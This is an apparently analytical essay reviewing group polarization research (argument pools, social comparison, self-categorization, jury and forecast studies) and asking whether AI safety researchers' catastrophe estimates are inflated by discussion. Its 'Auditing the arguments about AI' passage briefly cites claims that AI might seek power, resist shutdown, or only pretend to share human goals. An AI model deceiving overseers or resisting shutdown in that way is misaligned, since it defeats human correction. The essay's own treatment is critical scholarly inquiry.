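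To test the link properly, they ran a second experiment with groups of three, who talked more freely for 16 minutes. In half of the groups, they secretly told one member to reuse the others' arguments whenever possible. In the other half, they told that member to avoid doing so. Repeating one's view had a larger effect in the groups with the designated echo. However, these groups did not polarize reliably more overall. The contrast between them was also weaker than planned, because students kept borrowing arguments even when told not to. (In the transcripts that the researchers checked, groups averaged 11 borrowed arguments with the echo and six without.)

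Repeating a view can make it more extreme. The researchers suggest this happens because people who keep returning to a subject pay more and more attention to the features that fit their opinion and gradually disregard the rest. Some mathematical models of opinion produce a similar effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, describes some in which every message pushes a person in its direction, whatever the person already thinks. If people treat their own opinion as a message, they can move further in the direction they already lean.

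The part of a shift that comes from people restating their own views is hard to defend. Someone who has said the same thing six times has no more evidence than someone who has said it once. Explaining a view can turn up a better argument for it, but it can also expose a flaw, so there is no obvious reason why it should nearly always make the view more extreme.

### Five people and five arguments

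Whether new arguments justify a shift is a harder question. In an invented example, five people are estimating the probability of some disaster. Before hearing any arguments, each would give odds of 1:9, or 10%. Each then learns one argument that doubles the odds to 2:9, or 18%. They meet to discuss the probability, and all five leave with an estimate of 78%.

If the five arguments are different and independent, this is exactly right. Each one doubles the odds, so together they multiply them by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. That gives odds of 32:9, or a probability of 78%, far above where even the most extreme member started. Anyone who stayed at 18% would be ignoring four of the five arguments.

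If all five people came with the same argument, they have learned nothing from each other. The right answer is still 18%, and they would reach 78% by counting one argument five times. They could make this mistake innocently if they had read different articles that all draw on the same report, or if they expressed one idea in five ways and took it for five ideas.

The pool may also contain five equally strong counterarguments that nobody brought, each of which halves the odds. These would cancel the five doublings, so the full evidence would support the 10% that everyone started with. The members who say 78% have correctly combined the arguments they heard, but those are only half of the evidence.

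| What is in the pool | Odds on the full evidence | Supported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent arguments | 32:9 | 78% |
| Three independent arguments, two of them held by two people each | 8:9 | 47% |
| One argument, held by all five | 2:9 | 18% |
| Five independent arguments and five counterarguments that nobody brought | 1:9 | 10% |

A survey taken before and after the meeting would show the same result in every row, with five people moving from 18% to 78%. The five people can't tell which row describes them either if they share only their 18% estimates. They have to ask each other for reasons and check whether those reasons are really different.

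Missing counterarguments are harder to spot, but the group can get a hint from how it formed. If five members each picked an argument at random from an evenly split pool, all five would pick arguments for disaster only once in 32 tries. In a group of random people, such agreement is therefore decent evidence that the pool leans toward disaster. If the group formed because its members already agreed, the agreement was guaranteed and is no evidence about the pool. The arguments still count, but the members should assume that somebody outside the group has other arguments.

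The example also suggests why polarization could raise an estimate of 20%, even though the neutral point on the log-odds scale is 50%. In persuasive arguments theory, the neutral point is the estimate people would give if they had no arguments. For the five people in the example that is 10%, so 18% already leans toward disaster and discussion raises their estimates. For real people, the starting point is unknown, perhaps even to them.

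### Can a group polarize rationally?

*Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) gives one of the clearest accounts of how group polarization can be rational, although Sunstein has spent much of his career warning about it. In the paper's model, people estimate an unknown quantity that is 0 on average, and each person gets one noisy signal about it. Because one signal is weak evidence, a sensible person with a signal of 2 gives an estimate much closer to 0.

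In their example, three people have signals of 0, 1 and 2, which are noisy enough that each person should report only a fifth of their signal. They therefore say 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When they pool the signals, they have three times as much information and less reason to be cautious, so they should all say 0.43. This is more extreme than any of their earlier estimates, even though all three people are perfectly rational.

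*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes computer simulations of the same idea, with separate arguments in place of signals. Each simulated agent begins with some of the available evidence and passes it on to others. The agents update their beliefs correctly and never count an argument twice. In most of the 800 runs, the group's average belief moved further in the direction it already leaned.

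The simulations offer an innocent explanation of why argument pools lean. If a claim is true, strong evidence for it is more likely to exist than equally strong evidence against it. The pool therefore tends to lean toward the truth, as do people's samples of it, and sharing those samples moves the group further in that direction. This works only if the agents sample the evidence fairly. The agents also know exactly how much weight each piece deserves, which people arguing about unprecedented disasters don't know.

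Glaeser and Sunstein don't think most real groups polarize this way. They argue that people are "Credulous Bayesians", who update on what others say as if every opinion were unbiased and independent. Suppose half the noise in the three signals is shared because all three people read the same newspaper. The correct pooled estimate then falls from 0.43 to 0.27, but Credulous Bayesians still say 0.43 and are more confident than they should be.

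Adding more people can then increase the error. With the same figures, one person acting alone has an average squared error of 0.20. A group of ten who allow correctly for the shared newspaper reduces this only to 0.17. A group of ten complete Credulous Bayesians has an error of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing and always guesses 0.

As evidence for credulity, Glaeser and Sunstein point out that the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs polarized even though their members had little new to tell each other. They say the public had already debated affirmative action and same-sex unions so much that the discussions added essentially nothing, and that few participants knew enough to say anything new about climate change.

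This is plausible but not conclusive, because it is based on how familiar the issues were rather than on a count of which arguments each participant had heard before. An argument that was well known nationally could still have been new to someone in Boulder. Brauer and colleagues coded arguments as new or repeated, but only within the discussion, so an argument coded as new may have been one that everyone already knew.

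### Should pooled forecasts be more extreme?

Averaging many people's probability forecasts tends to give a result too close to 50%, and moving it toward 0% or 100% often makes it more accurate. Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). First, random errors near either end of the scale have more room toward the middle, so they pull the average toward 50%. Second, individual forecasters stay moderate because they know they lack much of the available information. The group as a whole has more of that information, so its forecast should be more extreme.

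This justifies polarization only under certain conditions, because the adjustment makes up for information that forecasters have not yet shared. Satopää and colleagues (2014) model how far to push the average according to how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If they all know the same things, no adjustment is needed. Once the five people in the example have talked and all say 78%, each of their estimates already includes all five arguments, so making the average more extreme would count those arguments again.

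The direction of the adjustment also matters. One common method multiplies the log-odds of the average by a factor greater than 1, which moves the average further from 50%. Doubling the log-odds of 18% lowers it to about 5%, even though five independent arguments justify 78%. So a group that believes in a 20% chance of catastrophe can't cite this research as a reason to go higher unless it can show that people without its arguments would start much lower. Pooled forecasts also sometimes need to become less extreme. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) propose a Bayesian method of combining probabilities in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*.

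### What the philosophers disagree about

Philosophers have mostly argued about a related problem, whether two people's opinions can rationally move apart after they see the same evidence. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) reviews several models in which they can, for instance because the people are unsure how reliable the evidence is. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* objects that leaving out the exchange between the parties disconnects the problem from real public debate. Still, some of the arguments also apply to a group whose members talk mainly to each other.

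In *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, Westfall builds on an argument by Thomas Kelly to defend people who examine evidence against their views more closely than evidence for them. Suppose someone reads one study for gun control and one against it, checks the unwelcome study harder, and finds a flaw in it. The only flaw they know of is in the study that challenges their view, so given what they know, they should become more confident in what they already believed.

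Emily McWilliams objects that the welcome study may be just as flawed as the unwelcome one, and that the reader would have noticed the flaws if they had wanted to. On her view, these unnoticed flaws are part of the reader's evidence and undermine the extra confidence. Westfall replies that, by this standard, nobody who overlooks a flaw is justified, however subtle the flaw. He would rather require a minimum level of scrutiny, although he admits he doesn't know where to set it.

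Westfall may well be right that such people aren't being irrational, but his defence is less reassuring to an outsider deciding whether to trust their number. Suppose someone brings the five people the five missing counterarguments. They examine these closely, reject three and keep all five of their own arguments, which gives 47%. If they had examined their own arguments just as closely and rejected three of those too, they would be back at 10%. The 47% would be far too high even if every objection they made to the counterarguments was sound.

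D. J. Singer and colleagues also argue that rational belief formation can produce polarization, though by polarization they mean the division of a society into separate camps. They quote Sunstein's statement that "entirely rational processes" may shift people toward factual mistakes. The five people who never hear the counterarguments are an example.

In *The Philosophy of Group Polarization*, Broncano-Berrocal and Carter defend the view that group polarization is a "collective epistemic vice", a bad intellectual trait of the group as a whole. This seems a reasonable description of a group that never looks for counterarguments, even if no individual member has done anything obviously wrong, but it is a harsh description of five people who pooled five independent arguments and got the right answer.

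According to Boston Review's *Polarization or Propaganda*, the philosopher Robert Talisse thinks we should recognise that group polarization has shaped us as well as our opponents, and that much of our own political confidence is irrational and unsupported. This is a good reason to recheck our beliefs, but it doesn't establish that any particular belief is unjustified. If a discussion made someone more confident, how far they should back down depends on how many independent arguments they heard in it, which we can't infer from the rise in confidence alone.

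### Auditing the arguments about AI

The same goes for estimates of AI risk, where one can only guess at the pool of arguments without a count. Members of the AI safety community probably hear very often that AI systems with almost any goal would have reasons to seek power and resist being switched off, that companies are racing each other, and that training might produce a system that only pretends to share human goals. They probably hear less often, and less sympathetically, that institutions usually adapt to new technologies, that developers would notice and fix many failures before any system was powerful enough to be catastrophic, or that earlier predictions of doom have a poor record. To audit the pool, researchers could sample real discussions and code each argument, as Brauer and colleagues did, as new, repeated by the same speaker or borrowed from someone else. They would also ask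 members which arguments they had already known, because only new ones can justify a shift. They would then group arguments that rest on the same assumption. Five detailed stories about how an AI system might take over could all depend on its having goals that conflict with ours, in which case they shouldn't be treated as five independent doublings. Finally, they would ask well-informed sceptics to list their best arguments, then check how many of these come up and whether anyone presents them in a form the sceptics would accept. An experiment could then vary which arguments a group hears. The count alone wouldn't measure how strong the arguments are, but it would show whether members are hearing many different reasons to worry or the same few repeatedly.

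## How do comparison with others and group identity push members further?

People can leave a meeting with a higher estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe even if nobody gave them a good reason to raise it and they learned nothing about the risk itself. They may have noticed that everyone else was more worried than they had supposed, or they may have begun to think of themselves as part of the group. Psychologists call the first explanation social comparison and the second self-categorization.

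### Wanting to be slightly ahead

The psychologist David Myers wrote a choice dilemma about Helen, who makes a comfortable living writing pulp westerns and has an idea for a serious novel. A typical reader advises her to write the novel if it has at least a 4 in 10 chance of success, but guesses that most other people would require 5 or 6 in 10.

Most readers therefore think they are bolder than average, though some of them must be wrong. When they meet, they find that the others are about as bold as they are and a few are bolder. Anyone who still wants to be slightly ahead of the group now has to put the chance of catastrophe at 3 in 10.

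Hale (1984), in *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, sets out the assumptions behind the social comparison explanation. People want to equal or exceed the average member on whatever the group values. They wrongly believe that they already do, and they adjust once they see the other members' actual answers. Ordinary conformity, by contrast, pulls people toward the average and so leaves the average roughly where it was.

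*Will Distributed GSS Groups Make More Extreme Decisions?* (Sia, Tan and Wei, 1996) distinguishes one-upmanship from a less vain form of social comparison, in which members correct a mistaken belief about the group. Some people prefer a bolder answer from the start but hold back because they don't want to stand out. They stop holding back when they learn that others are bold too.

For catastrophe estimates, it matters a lot whether people change their beliefs or only what they say. Suppose a researcher privately believes the risk is 30% but says 10% to avoid sounding strange. If she learns that her colleagues say 30% and then says so herself, her stated estimate triples and becomes more honest, but her belief hasn't changed.

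The evidence that people misjudge the group is fairly good. In a long series of studies, people placed their own answer between what they thought others would say and what they considered ideal. Oddly, this pattern appears only when people give their own answer first. It's also unclear how well the size of the misjudgement predicts the shift. Hale reports that correlational studies found little connection, while experiments that grouped people by the size of their misjudgement had mixed but somewhat better results.

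To apply the theory to AI, we need to know which answers the group admires. Boldness is attractive in Helen's case, but it isn't obvious whether a group would admire a higher or lower probability of catastrophe. Estimates should rise in a group that admires people for taking danger seriously and fall in one that admires sobriety. Researchers could ask members which estimate they would respect most.

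### Positions without arguments

If comparison is enough to move people, seeing other people's answers should shift their own without any discussion. In the first experiments to test this, people answered, saw the others' answers, and answered again. Several of these experiments found no reliable shift, and in the rest the shift was consistently smaller than after a discussion, often about half the size. One possible reason is that people who have already committed to an answer don't like to change it without an excuse, and a discussion gives them one.

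In 1974, Myers and his colleagues showed one group of participants how a control group had answered three dilemmas, without first asking the participants for their own answers. The participants then gave more polarized answers than the control group had. According to Hale, the shifts in designs like this have been about as large as those after discussion.

In 1977, Myers also showed new participants the answers of the people who had shifted, to see whether the new participants would go further still. They gave more extreme answers than the original control group, but no more extreme than the answers they had seen. This is some evidence against a runaway process in which each person gives a more extreme answer than the last. If AI researchers behave similarly, a published list of high estimates might raise newcomers' estimates to its level but not beyond it.

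Sia and colleagues studied the effect of sharing positions without reasons in a larger experiment, with 520 students in groups of five. Each group chose a plan to increase a company's market share. The plans ranged from a 10% to a 90% chance of success, with payoffs that made them all equally valuable on average, so there was no correct answer. Half the groups exchanged only their positions over up to four rounds, and the other half exchanged reasons too. Some groups sat together, while partitions separated the members of others.

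When groups exchanged only positions, members changed their own preferences more if partitions separated them. So comparison doesn't seem to require people to see each other, which is relevant to a community that does much of its arguing online.

People who change their estimates after seeing other members' numbers, but not their arguments, may be responding to evidence rather than trying to impress anyone, because the other members may know something they don't. Someone who sees five estimates of 18% might guess that the reasons behind them differ, and go above 18%. Whether that guess is sensible depends on how much the others' information overlaps.

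### The Sanders and Baron dispute

By 1975, Burnstein and Vinokur thought that psychologists could discard social comparison in favour of persuasive arguments theory. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected in 1977 that comparison motivates the shift and arguments only assist it. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur replied that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization.

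In 1973, Burnstein and Vinokur tested whether groups polarize even when members don't know where the others stand, which would show that comparison isn't necessary. They told participants that some of them would have to argue for positions they didn't hold. In one condition, everyone actually argued for their own position, so members heard sincere arguments but had reason to doubt their sincerity. Members still shifted on all but one of the dilemmas.

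Sanders and Baron pointed out that the deception had not worked well. Only 14% of the participants had no idea which positions the others were arguing for, and 23% correctly guessed that everyone was sincere. When Sanders and Baron repeated the experiment with five dilemmas, they found a shift on only one.

The 1974 experiment by Myers and his colleagues is a better test. Another group of participants discussed the dilemmas before seeing the response scale, so nobody could announce a number. These participants also polarized relative to the control group. They could presumably still tell who wanted Helen to write her novel, but they didn't need to know anyone's exact position to polarize.

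Vinokur, Trope and Burnstein collected the arguments that people gave for their choices. Around 70% were about outcomes, such as what Helen would gain or lose, and fewer than 10% were about whether taking a risk is admirable in itself. The outcome arguments also predicted the shifts much better (a correlation of 0.63, against 0.16). These results are weaker evidence against social comparison than they seem, because someone who moves to 3 in 10 in order to seem bold is unlikely to give that as the reason.

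Burnstein, Vinokur and Trope gave people either five or 25 arguments and showed them the positions of either one person or five. More arguments produced larger shifts, but seeing more people's positions made no reliable difference overall. However, people who saw five positions and only a few arguments did shift on the risky dilemmas, which suggests that comparison had some effect.

In 1975, Burnstein and Vinokur showed people the choices others had made on a dilemma. Some participants then wrote arguments about that dilemma, and others worked on an unrelated one. Only the first group shifted their positions. Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that other people's positions matter only because they prompt us to think up reasons for them. Hale is not convinced, because the unrelated task could also have stopped people from thinking about how they compared with the others.

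Neither side clearly won the debate. Comparison is probably not necessary for polarization, but the evidence that it can't cause polarization alone is weak. Part of the disagreement is about what to call a two-step process. If a researcher sees that a colleague says 60%, wonders why, and thinks of some reasons, both the number and the reasons have contributed to any shift in the researcher's own estimate.

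Her reasons may be good, but whether they justify such a shift depends on how she looked for them. If she searched only for reasons to say 60%, and would have found equally good reasons for 5% had her colleague said that, she has built her own one-sided argument pool.

### What Isenberg's review can settle

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis combined about a decade of these studies. According to Sia and colleagues, he concluded that both mechanisms contribute to polarization and that arguments tend to have the stronger effect.

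This ranking is less informative than it seems, because the size of an effect depends on how strong a cause the experimenter supplies. Twenty-five arguments are a lot, but five strangers' answers to a question about a novelist exert very little social pressure compared with several years among colleagues whose respect matters to one's career. An average over laboratory studies, which have relied heavily on choice dilemmas, also cannot be used to determine which mechanism dominates in a particular community or whether anyone's answer became more accurate.

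Later work also makes it harder to separate the effects of argument and comparison. Sia and colleagues cite Charles Pavitt's finding that group members mostly offer arguments for positions they already prefer. They also cite Heath and Gonzalez, who found that people in meetings tend to use other members' arguments to justify their own positions rather than to gather information. If so, comparison may cause some of the effect credited to arguments.

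Arguments tend to matter more than comparison when a question is factual, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and less when it is about values, such as how long the sentence should be. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question, which suggests that arguments should matter more. But comparison may still matter, because nobody can check a catastrophe estimate, and the psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1954 that people compare themselves with others most when they have no objective way to check their opinions.

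Hale tested a version of Festinger's idea by varying how ambiguous the dilemmas were. In an experiment without discussion, information about other people's answers had more influence when ambiguity was high. In a second experiment, with discussion, members of high-ambiguity groups said others' choices influenced them more, but only the low-ambiguity groups made more extreme decisions. So ambiguity may make people rely on each other more without making the group more extreme.

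### Self-categorization

According to self-categorization theory, people who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the position they see as typical of it, called the group's prototype. In *Social Identity, Self-Categorization, and the Communication of Group Norms*, Hogg and Reid (2006) describe prototypes as dependent on context and as capturing what is distinctive about a group. The prototype should be close to the positions of other members and far from those of outsiders. It therefore depends on who the outsiders are, and isn't always the group's average position.

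Suppose five people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10 and answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The average is 6. If they aren't comparing themselves with another group, 6 is also the most typical answer, because it is closest to the others, at an average distance of 1.5 points. The person at 7 is 1.75 points from the others on average, and the person at 8 is 2.5 points from them.

Now suppose a group of sceptics arrives who all answer 2. A simple way to score each member is to divide their average distance from the rivals by their average distance from their own group. The person at 6 gets 4 / 1.5 = 2.67 and the person at 7 gets 5 / 1.75 = 2.86, so the prototype has moved to 7 even though nobody has offered an argument. If all five members adopt 7 as their answer, their average rises by a point.

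| Rivals | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Score at 7 | Score at 8 | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics at 2 | 0.80 | 1.71 | 2.67 | **2.86** | 2.40 | 7 |
| Alarmed people at 10 | 2.40 | **2.86** | 2.67 | 1.71 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Equal numbers of both | 1.60 | 2.29 | **2.67** | 2.29 | 1.60 | 6 |

By the same calculation, the group becomes calmer if its rivals are more alarmed than it is. If there are rivals on both sides, the prototype stays at the average. The result also depends on how spread out the group's answers are. With answers of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the prototype would stay at 6 even with sceptics at 2.

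If group identity drives the shift, the person at 8 should come down to 7 when facing the sceptics, because 8 is too far from the rest of her group to be typical of it. She would have no reason to come down if she wanted to be ahead of the others.

### Does a rival group make the difference?

Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson tested the theory with choice dilemmas in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference* (1990). They predicted the same pattern as in the table. A group facing a cautious rival should become riskier, a group facing a risky rival should become more cautious, and a group between two rivals should not polarize. On dilemmas that usually produce risky, neutral or cautious answers, participants gave their own recommendations, agreed on one as a group, and then gave their own again.

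As self-categorization theory predicts, participants converged on a riskier position on the risky dilemmas and a more cautious one on the cautious dilemmas. But persuasive arguments theory and social comparison theory also predict this. Self-categorization theory differs from them in predicting an effect of rivals.

In another experiment, people gave their opinions on an issue individually, and the researchers drew some people's attention to a group with opposing views. When people were more conscious of their own group, they tended to express more polarized opinions. This fits the theory well, though the opinions they expressed may differ from those they held. Lee (2009), in *Does Optimal Distinctiveness Contribute Group Polarization?*, cites Diane Mackie's 1986 work, another standard reference on the subject, as showing that people become more extreme after learning that others in their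 group have similar attitudes.

Krizan and Baron (2006), in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas*, present the most direct challenge to the group identity explanation. They had groups discuss choice dilemmas and told only some of the groups about an outside group's positions. This made no difference to how far the groups polarized. Participants rarely thought about outsiders unless prompted, and those who did polarized no more than the rest. Participants did identify with their own groups, but how strongly they identified was unrelated to how closely they followed the group's consensus afterwards.

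Robert Baron wasn't a neutral party, since he had defended social comparison in 1977, but this is still strong evidence that people can polarize on choice dilemmas without a rival group in mind. It is weaker evidence about AI, because some people build careers and friendships around their views on AI risk, while few define themselves by their answers to choice dilemmas.

*The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes* reports an experiment in a more natural setting, in which people in different places discussed a topic by e-mail for two weeks. The researchers varied how strongly participants identified with their group and whether others could identify them personally. Social identity theory, the broader theory behind self-categorization, predicted uninhibited behaviour fairly well but did not correctly predict polarization.

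Self-categorization has less support than the other two explanations. It could still matter for people with a strong shared identity and obvious opponents, such as some who argue about AI, but these experiments don't test such people.

### Saying it and believing it

Someone may give a higher estimate in front of colleagues without believing it. Psychologists call this public compliance and distinguish it from private change, in which the person's belief also changes. If a community's members were only complying, their published estimates would be misleading, but an anonymous survey might reveal what they think. The survey would also pick up any private change, but it wouldn't show whether that change was justified.

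Much of the change in the classic experiments was probably in people's private views. Hale notes that in a 1962 study of choice dilemmas, people's individual answers still showed the shift up to six weeks after the discussion. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* describes a 1998 study by Liu and Latané in which participants still held their group's more extreme position two weeks later. The chapter takes this as a sign that people had learned new arguments. It could equally mean that they had adopted the group's position as their own, since a belief can last without being well supported.

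People are also poor judges of how much their own views have changed. Jessica Keating and her collaborators asked small like-minded groups to compare Barack Obama and George W. Bush as presidents. Afterwards, participants underestimated how far their views had shifted because they misremembered their earlier views. Asking AI researchers whether their colleagues influenced them is therefore not much use without a record of their earlier estimates.

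Anonymity can increase polarization, even though it would seem to reduce the pressure to comply with the group. *Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication* reports that groups tended to polarize more when they discussed anonymously on computers in the same room, or from separate places, than when identified members used computers face to face. In an earlier paper, Sia and colleagues had suggested that this could happen because people can change their minds without losing face if nobody knows who they are. People who can't see one another also seem to engage in more one-upmanship, so impressing an audience may not be its only purpose.

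These experiments made the discussion itself anonymous. To measure compliance, researchers should instead have everyone join the same discussion, then randomly assign each person to give signed or anonymous answers. Any difference between the two sets of answers would come from the signature.

### Predictions about catastrophe estimates

Applied to a group that already leans toward high estimates of AI risk, the three mechanisms make different predictions.

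| Mechanism | Signed or anonymous final answers | A rival camp of sceptics | Estimates seen without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | No difference | No effect if merely mentioned; convergence if the sceptics bring new arguments | Little change, unless members think up reasons themselves |
| Social comparison | Signed answers higher, if members want to impress colleagues | Little effect if merely mentioned; the gap widens if each camp compares itself with its own side | Members who had underestimated their colleagues move up |
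| Self-categorization | Both shift, if members are thinking of themselves as part of the group | Mentioning the sceptics is enough to push estimates up | Members follow estimates from their own group more than those from outsiders |

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict about rivals. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports that attitudes converged, which counts against social comparison as the main force when both sides can argue. Self-categorization predicts that members of the AI safety community would lower their estimates if they compared themselves with people who are certain of doom and saw those people as outsiders, which critics of the community might not expect.

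Signed answers are harder to interpret. A large gap between signed and anonymous estimates would suggest compliance, but finding no gap would not rule out comparison, because people may want to see themselves as comparing well with others. Signing could also either raise or lower estimates. A researcher who works with policymakers might sign a lower number than she believes so that they will take her seriously.

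Showing people bare estimates is probably the most realistic of the three tests, because p(doom) numbers often circulate without the reasoning behind them. Researchers could show all participants the same numbers and vary only the stated source, either AI safety researchers or outsiders. Participants may still follow their own side because they think it knows more about AI, so the researchers would also have to ask how well informed participants think each source is.

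## Does the shift appear in probability estimates?

Probability estimates seem to shift when groups discuss them, but there is less evidence for this than for shifts in attitudes, because most of the classic experiments asked people what they favoured or how much risk they would accept. It's also unclear which way a group would move if its members put the risk of AI catastrophe at 15%, since a probability scale has no neutral point as obvious as "neither agree nor disagree".

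### Experiments on likelihoods

In 1971 the psychologist Willem Doise reanalysed data that Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach had published in 1966. Participants had estimated how likely various events were, from 0% to 100%, and then discussed each one until their group agreed on a figure. According to Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude in *Group-Induced Extremization* (1973), the groups' figures were further from 50% than their members' average had been. However, the members' own estimates did not become more extreme and, if anything, ended up slightly closer to 50%.

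These results are compatible. Suppose four people put the chance of an event at 10%, 30%, 40% and 70%, for an average of 37.5%. After a discussion, the person at 70% lowers their estimate to 50% and nobody else changes theirs. The group's average falls to 32.5%, which is further from 50%, but the members' average distance from 50% falls from 22.5 points to 17.5.

Lamm and colleagues suspected that this kind of change, in which a minority gives way to the majority, explained much of the early evidence that groups become more extreme. If so, that evidence is a poor guide to groups whose members already agree, because they have no minority to give way. In another 1971 experiment, David Myers and George Bishop used only questions on which people clearly leaned one way, and found that members' own positions did become more extreme. But their participants chose between two courses of action rather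 than estimating probabilities.

Helmut Lamm later summarised eleven experiments, most of them from West Germany, in *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* (1988). They covered people's willingness to take risks, their probability estimates and their positions in negotiations. Almost all showed group polarization, and the results fitted persuasive arguments theory somewhat better than social comparison. This is decent evidence that the effect extends to probability estimates, but a tally across three kinds of task doesn't show how far those estimates typically shift.

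### Further from what?

A "more extreme" estimate could be one further from 50% or one further from what outsiders think. If outsiders put the risk at 5% and members of the AI safety community start between 5% and 50%, becoming more extreme should lower their estimates in the first sense and raise them in the second. The suspicion that group polarization has raised the community's estimates therefore depends on the second sense, at least for members who started below 50%.

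Sunstein and Hastie's rule of thumb, in which a median of 3 becomes 2 on a scale from 0 to 8, fits the first meaning. They offer it as an illustration, not as the result of a particular experiment. Their scale also has two possible neutral points, because its midpoint is 4 but the labels in Chicago Booth's excerpt put "fifty-fifty" at 5. A group with a median of 4.5 would lean toward "yes" if the neutral point is 4 and toward "no" if it is 5.

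The two meanings often make the same prediction:

| Group's starting estimate | "More extreme" means further from 50% | "More extreme" means further from outsiders at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Falls | Falls |
| 15% | Falls | Rises |
| 60% | Rises | Rises |

They disagree only about groups that start between the outsiders' estimate and 50%. Unfortunately, that range includes some of the people we are most interested in, such as the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, who said 20%, and Paul Christiano, who said 46%.

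A test for group polarization has to specify in advance whether the term means movement away from 50% or away from outsiders' estimates. Otherwise, a rise in the group's estimates could be counted as movement away from outsiders and a fall as movement away from 50%, so the hypothesis would predict nothing. A test that uses outsiders' estimates also has to specify in advance who the outsiders are, because AI researchers, superforecasters and the public give different numbers.

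Doise's reanalysis supports the first meaning, at least for the figures that groups agree on. But he measured distance from 50% and had no outside group to compare with, so his result doesn't rule out the second.

The direct evidence for the second meaning is weak. In an earlier experiment, Doise asked students to judge their own school, and had some of them also guess what students at a rival school thought of it. Groups that thought about the rival shifted further, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, even on a lenient test, and it disappeared when the students answered alone again. Krizan and Baron found that an outside group made no difference.

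A group could still move away from outsiders without thinking about them. If the neutral point is the estimate people would give without any arguments, as in persuasive arguments theory, outsiders who haven't heard a community's arguments may be the best guide to that point. Sceptics who know the arguments and reject them are not a guide to it.

Growing confidence could also push estimates in either direction. Sunstein and Hastie argue that unsure people give moderate answers, and become more extreme when others agree with them. This is simple enough for attitudes, but the effect on a probability estimate depends on what the person was unsure about. Someone who says 15% because she thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but worries that she has missed something, should lower her estimate when her colleagues agree. Another person may find the arguments for catastrophe convincing enough to justify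 60%, but say 15% because most experts disagree with him. If his colleagues also find the arguments convincing, he may stop deferring to the experts and raise his estimate. Someone who becomes more confident that 15% is the right number shouldn't change the estimate.

### Juries and dollars

Some discussions push numbers up even when the group doesn't start out high. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reports a study of how more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, decided on punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment. Jurors recorded their own judgments before deliberating, so the researchers could compare these with the jury's verdict.

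When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be on a bounded scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as expected from group polarization. When they set awards in dollars, the awards were systematically higher than the median juror had wanted before the discussion. The researchers call this increase the "severity shift".

They attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people who argue for a higher award have an advantage over people who argue for a lower one. Discussions of AI risk might have a similar asymmetry, because it's fairly easy to describe a new way for things to go wrong and hard to show that none of the possible ways will happen. Or low estimates could have the advantage, if high ones sound like science fiction.

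An upward asymmetry would differ from group polarization because it would raise estimates whichever way a group leaned. If sceptics who start at 0.1% raise their estimates after talking only to each other, an asymmetry would explain the change better than polarization, which should lower their estimates.

Sunstein and colleagues also found that deliberation made dollar awards, which were already erratic, even less predictable. People have no natural sense of how many dollars correspond to "very severe", so a jury can agree on severity and still pick a strange number. Catastrophe estimates may have the same problem, since it's not obvious whether "quite worried" means 2% or 20%.

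### Partisan crowds that exchanged numbers

*Deliberating about Dollars* shows that discussion can shift numbers a long way. But *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019) is evidence that like-minded people can exchange numbers without going to extremes. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked supporters of the two main US parties politically charged factual questions with numerical answers. Participants saw estimates only from fellow supporters of their party and could then revise their own.

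Their estimates became more accurate. Estimates within each party became more similar, but the two parties also moved closer together, even though neither saw the other's answers. This fits poorly with the second meaning of "more extreme", under which the parties should have moved apart.

Seeing each other's numbers can move a group's average if some people adjust their estimates and others don't. Suppose three people say 10%, 10% and 40%, for an average of 20%. If everyone moves halfway to the average, they end up at 15%, 15% and 30%, and the average is still 20%. If the person at 40% stays put while the others move halfway, the average rises to 23%. If that person moves halfway and the other two stay put, it falls to 17%. The average moves toward whoever holds firm, which improves it if those people have the better answers.

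Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found that sharing estimates can pull people closer to a group figure that is badly wrong, especially in tasks that need memory or mental calculation. To correct for this, their method uses the estimates of people who resist social influence. This method is harder to justify for AI risk, since the people who don't change their estimates may be the best informed or just the most committed.

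The partisan result may not apply to AI for other reasons too. Participants exchanged numbers, not arguments, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of persuasive arguments. The questions also had known answers. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker points out that participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. AI safety researchers presumably want to be accurate too, but nobody can check their estimates and reward the good ones.

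Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether people benefit from seeing each other's estimates depends on the combination of how those estimates are initially distributed and how centralized the network is. A network is centralized when a few people influence many others. This may well describe a community in which everyone knows the p(doom) of a handful of famous researchers. If so, the accuracy of those researchers would be unusually important.

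### When the scale changes the answer

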